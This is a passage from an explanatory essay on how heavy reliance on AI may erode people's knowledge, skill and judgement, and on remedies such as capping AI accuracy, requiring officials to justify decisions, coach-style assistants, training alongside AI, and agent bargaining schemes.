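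Researchers can reduce both problems by breaking down their published results in several ways, such as by region, age, sex and how much people use AI, and by choosing those breakdowns before they see the answers. They still need enough respondents in each group. A survey of 1,000 people split into ten regions, two sexes and three age groups has about 17 people in each combination, too few to estimate each one separately.

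### Has any AI system changed as a result?

Measuring preferences does little for people in region B if the AI still treats them as it did before. Some evidence suggests that companies pay attention to such data, but it is hard to check. Anthropic writes that its interviews inform how it builds Claude and that they reinforced the importance of work already under way. That may be true, but the company might have done the same work without the interviews.

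IDinsight makes a stronger claim about an earlier poll of Americans. It says the poll greatly changed Anthropic's moral approach compared with the views of the company's own staff, but it doesn't describe what changed. If the claim is right, it is evidence that public opinion can influence an AI system, though only Americans were polled. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for attempts to involve the public in writing the principles that guide such a system. They found only one, and it was limited to US citizens.

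The Recursive Public team sent its results to OpenAI, which had no obligation to act on them. In the Taiwanese process that inspired the project, discussions normally lead to a decision in parliament. Devine and colleagues concluded that future discussions should be clearly connected to outcomes participants care about, and suggested that a company start with one concrete decision.

The Collective Intelligence Project is trying another way to give its results influence. Agnew describes plans to use the Global Dialogues to test "digital twins", which are AI systems that imitate how particular groups would answer. A developer could then learn, for example, that its model predicts Brazilians' answers well but Kenyans' answers badly. But the tests would need many more people in each country than the dialogues seem to have. They could also encourage companies to consult digital twins instead of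 people, and a twin based on last year's answers wouldn't reflect changes in opinion since then.

The clearest case of such data changing decisions comes from outside AI. IDinsight worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to measure how people weigh health programmes against programmes that raise incomes. GiveWell uses the answers in the calculations that guide its spending, so a change in what people say they value can change where the money goes. An AI company could similarly publish, for each region, the figures its system used before and after a survey. For region B, the figure might be how many minutes of drivers' time the system treats as equal to one village's train. If the survey had made no difference, the two figures would be the same, and anyone in the region could ask why.

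## What else could keep people practised in judging?

Surveys and dashboards record what people want and what an AI does, but they don't give anyone practice in deciding. If a survey leaves an AI's figures for region B unchanged, anyone there can ask why, but somebody has to be able to answer. Some other remedies aim to give people practice in deciding, while others leave most decisions to AI but try to keep people in charge of the aims.

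| Remedy | What it mainly preserves | Main cost | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI advice less accurate | Shared knowledge and skill | Worse decisions now | Governments, probably together |
| Pool what people learn | Shared knowledge | Time to write it up | Professions and universities |
| Make delegating less tempting | Skill | Worse work at first | Users, employers and teachers |
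| Make people defend decisions | Reasons | Officials' and managers' time | Councils, employers and regulators |
| Have AI comment on people's own plans | Skill | Some of the gains from delegating | Designers and employers |
| Train people alongside the AI | Skill and reasons | Wages for work the AI has already done | Professions and governments |
| Let personal AI agents bargain | Preferences, in part | Reasons that few people see | Agent makers, courts and legislatures |
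| Pay suppliers for the outcomes people want | Preferences | Repeated interviews and audits | New intermediary organisations |
| Have a human panel judge a few cases | Preferences, and reasons in those cases | The panel's time | Councils |

### Making AI advice less accurate

The most drastic remedy comes from Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse, in which accurate AI advice discourages people from studying their own cases and so from adding to general knowledge. If people's effort responds strongly enough for knowledge to collapse, a regulator should temporarily ban agentic AI, which in this model means AI that advises people on their own cases, so that people have to learn for themselves again. Once general knowledge has recovered, the regulator should allow agentic AI again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level that maximises long-run welfare.

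The regulator enforces the cap by adding random errors to the advice. If an AI's passenger forecasts are typically off by 300 and the regulator adds errors of about 400, the forecasts people see are typically off by about 500.

The earlier doctors example shows why capping the AI might be worthwhile. Without AI, studying a case added 18 percentage points to a doctor's chance of success, but with AI it added less than 5, so many doctors stopped studying. Suppose a capped AI gives them a 70 per cent chance of being right about the patient without study and 88 per cent with it. They then succeed 63 per cent of the time without study and 79 per cent with it. Studying now adds 16 points, nearly as much as it did without AI, so doctors keep doing it and the profession keeps learning about the disease.

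The policy gives up correct decisions today. In the example, the cap lowers the success rate from 81 to 79 per cent, so about 18 more treatments in every 1,000 fail. Those patients are ill now, while the resulting knowledge mostly helps patients in later years. Banning the AI lowers the success rate more. If doctors' general knowledge has already fallen to a 50 per cent chance of being right about the disease, they succeed 45 per cent of the time with the uncapped AI and 40 per cent without it, even if they study every case.

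Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so their model gives no weight to the temporary losses during a ban. A government would have to give more weight to the near future. Suppose a ban costs a society 10 units of welfare a year for ten years, and the policy then makes it 4 units a year better off for ever. If the government values welfare 3 per cent less for each year of delay, the gain is worth about 99 units today, more than the loss of about 85. At 5 per cent, the gain is worth about 49 units, less than the loss of about 77.

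A ban may also be unnecessary or useless. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the research calls the two-phase policy necessary in general, but the paper says a society with enough general knowledge can go straight to the cap. A society whose knowledge has fallen too far would not recover even under a ban, because learning would no longer be worth the effort.

The analysis in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) generally favours faster adoption if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use. This is a different argument against delay, and it counts most strongly against banning AI before anyone has seen the harm. But it also applies to AI advice, because nobody has measured how sharply people cut their effort when AI advises them, and a country that banned such advice everywhere would have nowhere to measure it. Introducing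 the AI in some hospitals years before others would allow a comparison.

Kallel considers a cap politically unworkable. A developer that made its product worse would lose customers, so a cap would need international rules. Inspectors would also struggle to define accuracy, let alone check it in another country. Kallel accepts that individual professions might manage something similar, since several already restrict how their members give advice. Kallel also accepts that warnings like those on medicines would be a milder option.

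Kallel would rather help people share what they learn. A country can start this on its own, and no developer has to make a product worse. Programmers have long answered each other's questions publicly on Stack Overflow. Kallel cites a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, which found that questions there fell by about a quarter, relative to similar sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of the reasoning may have moved to private chats, where other programmers can't find it. A profession could reward members who publish their hard cases, and AI could help by turning a doctor's notes into a report. This would preserve general knowledge, but a resident still wouldn't learn from it why the town spends 40 per cent of its budget on rail.

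### Changing how people rely on AI

People could also use an accurate AI more carefully. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a planner ends up either fully skilled or delegating everything, depending on which side of a boundary they start on. Huang and Vishnoi suggest three ways to move that boundary.

The first option is for planners to cut their delegation faster than usual, perhaps twice as fast, when they do better than the AI, but still increase it at the normal speed when the AI does better. With an AI skill of 0.5 and the same settings as before, doubling the speed raises the share of tasks that a planner with a skill of 0.6 can safely delegate from about 43 to about 48 per cent. It doesn't change the outcome for anyone who starts out worse than the AI, because the rule applies only once they have overtaken it. Fewer people will be able to benefit as AI improves.

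Changing delegation habits more slowly in both directions would help some planners and harm others. At a tenth of the normal speed, the earlier planner who started with a skill of 0.4 would practise long enough to overtake the AI and become fully skilled, instead of delegating everything. At the normal speed, a planner with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 40 per cent of their work takes enough back in time to keep their skill, but at a tenth of that speed they fall behind the AI and lose that skill. Planners should therefore be slow to delegate more when they are beginners and quick to delegate less when they are experts.

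The second suggestion is to count the future loss of skill against delegating each time someone considers it. An AI with a skill of 0.8 has an average error score of 0.04. If an employer makes delegating inconvenient enough to add the equivalent of 0.21 to that score, the AI becomes only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5. The planner in the earlier example, whose prospects were reversed when the AI improved to 0.8, would then become fully skilled after all. In the meantime, the planner would make many forecasts by hand that the AI would have made much better, and passengers would bear some of the consequences.

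The third is to penalise people for AI-generated work, as a teacher might. In the model, even if the teacher always detected such work, the penalty would raise the same AI's error score only from 0.04 to 0.2. The penalty would also give students a reason to hide their use of AI, so the teacher would know less about how much they relied on it.

Huang and Vishnoi illustrate these ideas with simulations, not experiments. All three ideas aim to protect skill, but a planner who keeps making forecasts by hand may still not know why the council values a village's train as it does.

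### Making people defend their decisions

A duty to explain decisions is more likely to preserve the reasons behind them. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, describes a theoretical model, published in the *Academy of Management Review* in August 2026, of the practical wisdom managers need when no checklist will do, such as in a dispute with a supplier. In this model, managers under time pressure tend to accept the AI's first interpretation of a problem. They gather less information themselves, consult fewer colleagues, and face less of the uncertainty and disagreement that would have developed their judgement.

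Managers who know they will have to justify a decision to colleagues, customers or a regulator have more reason to check the AI's answer against direct evidence. They may also test their own reasoning by asking it for alternatives. According to the model, the same software could therefore weaken or strengthen managers' judgement, depending on whether they expect to have to justify their decisions.

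The evidence for this is indirect. Nordqvist cites a 2025 survey in which 319 people described 936 occasions when they used generative AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves. Such reports can't show what caused what. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, rewards and feedback made people more careful, but nobody had to explain anything.

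The duty to give reasons should cover decisions that follow the AI's advice as well as those that reject it. Virginia's rule on written reasons for sentences covered neither. People should also have to explain decisions in person, because otherwise a councillor could ask an AI to write the explanation. Nordqvist suggests asking whether the person responsible can explain a decision without the system's help.

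Defending 40 recommendations a quarter for half an hour each would take the town's council 20 hours. It could instead pick five at random once the public meeting has begun, which would take two and a half hours and still require councillors to prepare for all 40, as intended. A councillor who understood only half of the 40 would have about a 2 per cent chance of being asked only about those.

Councillors might become good at defending whatever the AI recommends. Residents could test for this by asking, for example, what a second bridge would change. Of the remedies that govern how people use AI, this one would do the most to ensure somebody knows why the town divides its money as it does.

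### Advisors, coaches and delegates

Designers can also decide how much thinking an AI leaves to its user. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI help in a bargaining game. Three players received chips of different colours, which were worth different amounts to each player. On each of nine turns, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined.

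The 243 participants, in 81 groups, played one game with each kind of AI help and could use or ignore it on every turn. The advisor recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move after the player had planned it. The delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. All three used the same Google model. The researchers measured each group's gain as a share of the largest possible gain and compared it with an average of 0.537 for groups without AI in an earlier study.

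| Kind of help | Participants who would choose it for another game | Group's gain compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | +0.006 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +0.084 |
| Coach | 15.2% | +0.026 |
| None | 21.4% | |

The most popular kind of help therefore brought the smallest gain. Only the delegate made a noticeable difference, and that result is uncertain. If the delegate had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 100, or 10 times in 100 after correcting for the testing of three kinds of help. Participants did not know that the AI could bargain better than people usually do, so their caution was reasonable. One participant said of the advisor, "I also like that I still have full control."

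People tended to propose cautious one-for-one chip swaps, while the delegate proposed larger, uneven trades that benefited both sides. Players with an advisor saw similar suggestions but changed them about 30 per cent of the time. Roughly half of the delegate's benefit seems to have gone to players who didn't use the delegate for their own offers, because they received better offers from those who did, though this estimate is also uncertain.

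The experiment did not measure what anyone learned or understood, and the chips had fixed values, so nobody had to decide what mattered. The coach seems the most promising for practice, since people have to think before it comments. Groups with a coach gained 0.058 less than those with a delegate, or about 6 per cent of the maximum possible gain, and the experiment is probably too small to establish that difference. But players kept their original offers about 70 per cent of the time after hearing the coach's comments, and few wanted to use it again. An employer who wanted staff to use a coach would probably have to offer no other kind of help.

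### Learning alongside the AI

Some work can't wait for people to think first. *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, the proposal by Zhu and colleagues that included the hypothetical energy schemes, therefore separates learning from production. When an AI repairs a fault in an online service, the company puts the tested repair into use at once. An engineer then reconstructs the fault in a separate copy of the system and tries other repairs there. Customers don't have to wait for this, and the engineer's mistakes don't affect them. The engineer has to finish before the next decision that depends on understanding the fault.

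The proposal acknowledges that urgent work could postpone this learning indefinitely, so somebody must be responsible for it and have a budget and a clear standard for completing it. The proposal also calls for a test whenever a new team takes over a system. Besides receiving the documents, the team would have to explain the system's limits, say which questions remain open, and know whom to ask about them.

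The proposal gives four reasons for people to understand what an AI does: to decide what to pursue, to act effectively, to govern themselves together, and to satisfy curiosity. Only the second reason, acting effectively, clearly weakens as AI gets better at the task.

The energy case illustrates the first and third. A resident can tell the system that land matters more than output without changing the real project, because the system keeps the plan with that weighting in a separate branch. Residents can support either plan or reject both, and the system records their reasons and disagreements. Only the body with legal authority can adopt a new aim.

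Residents who took part should be able to say why the community chose its plan, because they would have seen what the alternative offered. Nobody has tested the design. The paper concludes that ordinary planning software with saved versions and an approval process might work just as well, provided someone is required to follow up on what residents understood, so a town could try the idea without buying a new system.

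Learning alongside the AI also requires engineers and planners who know enough to reconstruct its work. Beginners used to learn by doing simpler tasks, many of which AI can now do. Suppose a region needs ten people who can check a transport budget. Each works for 30 years after eight years of training, so one retires about every three years. If the region stops taking trainees, it will still have ten checkers for the next eight years, because earlier trainees are still qualifying. By year 14, two posts are empty. If the region resumes training then, the first new trainees will qualify in year 22, when only about five checkers remain.

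Trainees could practise on old decisions. A trainer would hide the AI's recommendation, ask trainees for a budget, and then compare their budget with the AI's. Actual passenger numbers would show whose forecasts had been better, but not how much a village's train was worth. On that question, trainees would need to defend their answers to people who disagreed.

All this means paying people to do work an AI has already done. A single town has little reason to pay, because its trainees may leave for another town. A profession or a national government would therefore probably have to share the cost. Zhu and colleagues suggest that paid roles, research funding and professional status could support human expertise even when it doesn't improve the AI's output.

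### Leaving the work to AI and the aims to people

Other proposals accept that AI will carry out most decisions. One comes from Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences and bargains for them. The idea draws on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a deal that left both better off. Bargaining among thousands of people has always been too expensive, but AI agents could do it in a fraction of a second.

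In Krier's example, a child on a street has asthma, so the family's agent asks diesel trucks to pay to drive through. If the agents of 20 households each ask for 10 cents, a truck would have to pay $2, so it would take a detour that costs $1.50 instead. If someone needs to reach a hospital quickly, the agents drop the charge.

The result could reflect people's wishes in more detail than a ban or a vote, but the agents would make a huge number of such deals in the background, so residents might not know why their street was quiet. If residents would really have accepted 5 cents each, the truck should have driven through and paid them a dollar, and they might never find out that their agents had guessed wrong. A price also shows how much people mind something but not why, so the council couldn't tell whether residents objected to the fumes, which an electric truck would solve, or to the traffic.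 A reader replied that some of the effort Krier wants to remove is useful because it shows what people really want.

Krier wants some deals to be easier to inspect. A billionaire who wanted to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public offer, open to audit, to everyone who would lose access. On matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, each person's agent would have equal weight, however rich the person was. Krier recognises that somebody must first decide who has rights such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and that a poor farmer may sell such a right cheaply because they need the money. Krier leaves the choice of rights to democratic politics, which would give people practice in judging. But Krier would also let agents debate policy for their owners, so people might lose that practice too.

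The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* argues that individual agents would have little bargaining power, because a company like Google has no reason to negotiate a billion contracts worth 20 dollars each. It proposes intermediaries that group customers, ask what outcomes they want, and pay suppliers according to the outcomes they deliver. Some airlines already buy maintenance this way, paying according to whether their aircraft can fly on schedule.

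The proposal applies this to car repairs. Suppose an intermediary pays a garage 300 dollars for a repair and another 300 if the car still runs well six months later. A garage whose repairs last 90 per cent of the time receives 570 dollars per repair on average, and one whose repairs last 60 per cent of the time receives 480. If each repair costs the garage 500 dollars, only the first makes a profit.

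Customers would regularly have to say what they wanted and how it had turned out, which might help them keep track of their own preferences. They wouldn't necessarily learn why a repair had worked. But the Institute includes what a mechanic teaches a customer among the benefits to measure, so people who wanted to understand their cars could have the intermediary reward garages for explaining. The scheme relies heavily on the AI that interviews customers and judges the results. The AI could misunderstand customers, and garages could bribe them to report good results. The Institute wants intermediaries to be audited non-profit organisations that compete for customers, and planned a first trial with 200 people.

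Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed that people make a few well-considered judgements and AI systems extend them to many other decisions. The town could apply this to 2,000 small transport decisions a year, such as where buses stop. Several AI systems would predict how a panel of residents would decide each one. The town would then pick 40 cases at random for the panel to decide without seeing the predictions, and the most accurate system would decide the rest. At three hours a case, the panel would work for 120 hours instead of 6,000.

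The panel's members would stay in practice and could publish their reasons in those 40 cases. In the other 1,960, the town could say only that the system predicted the panel would decide that way, unless a resident had the right to ask the panel for a hearing. Choosing cases at random would also miss most of the rare ones. If 20 of the 2,000 decisions would each remove a village's only bus stop, the panel would have about a two-thirds chance of hearing none of them. The town would do better to send the panel all 20, because residents are most likely to question those decisions. This would take another 60 hours.
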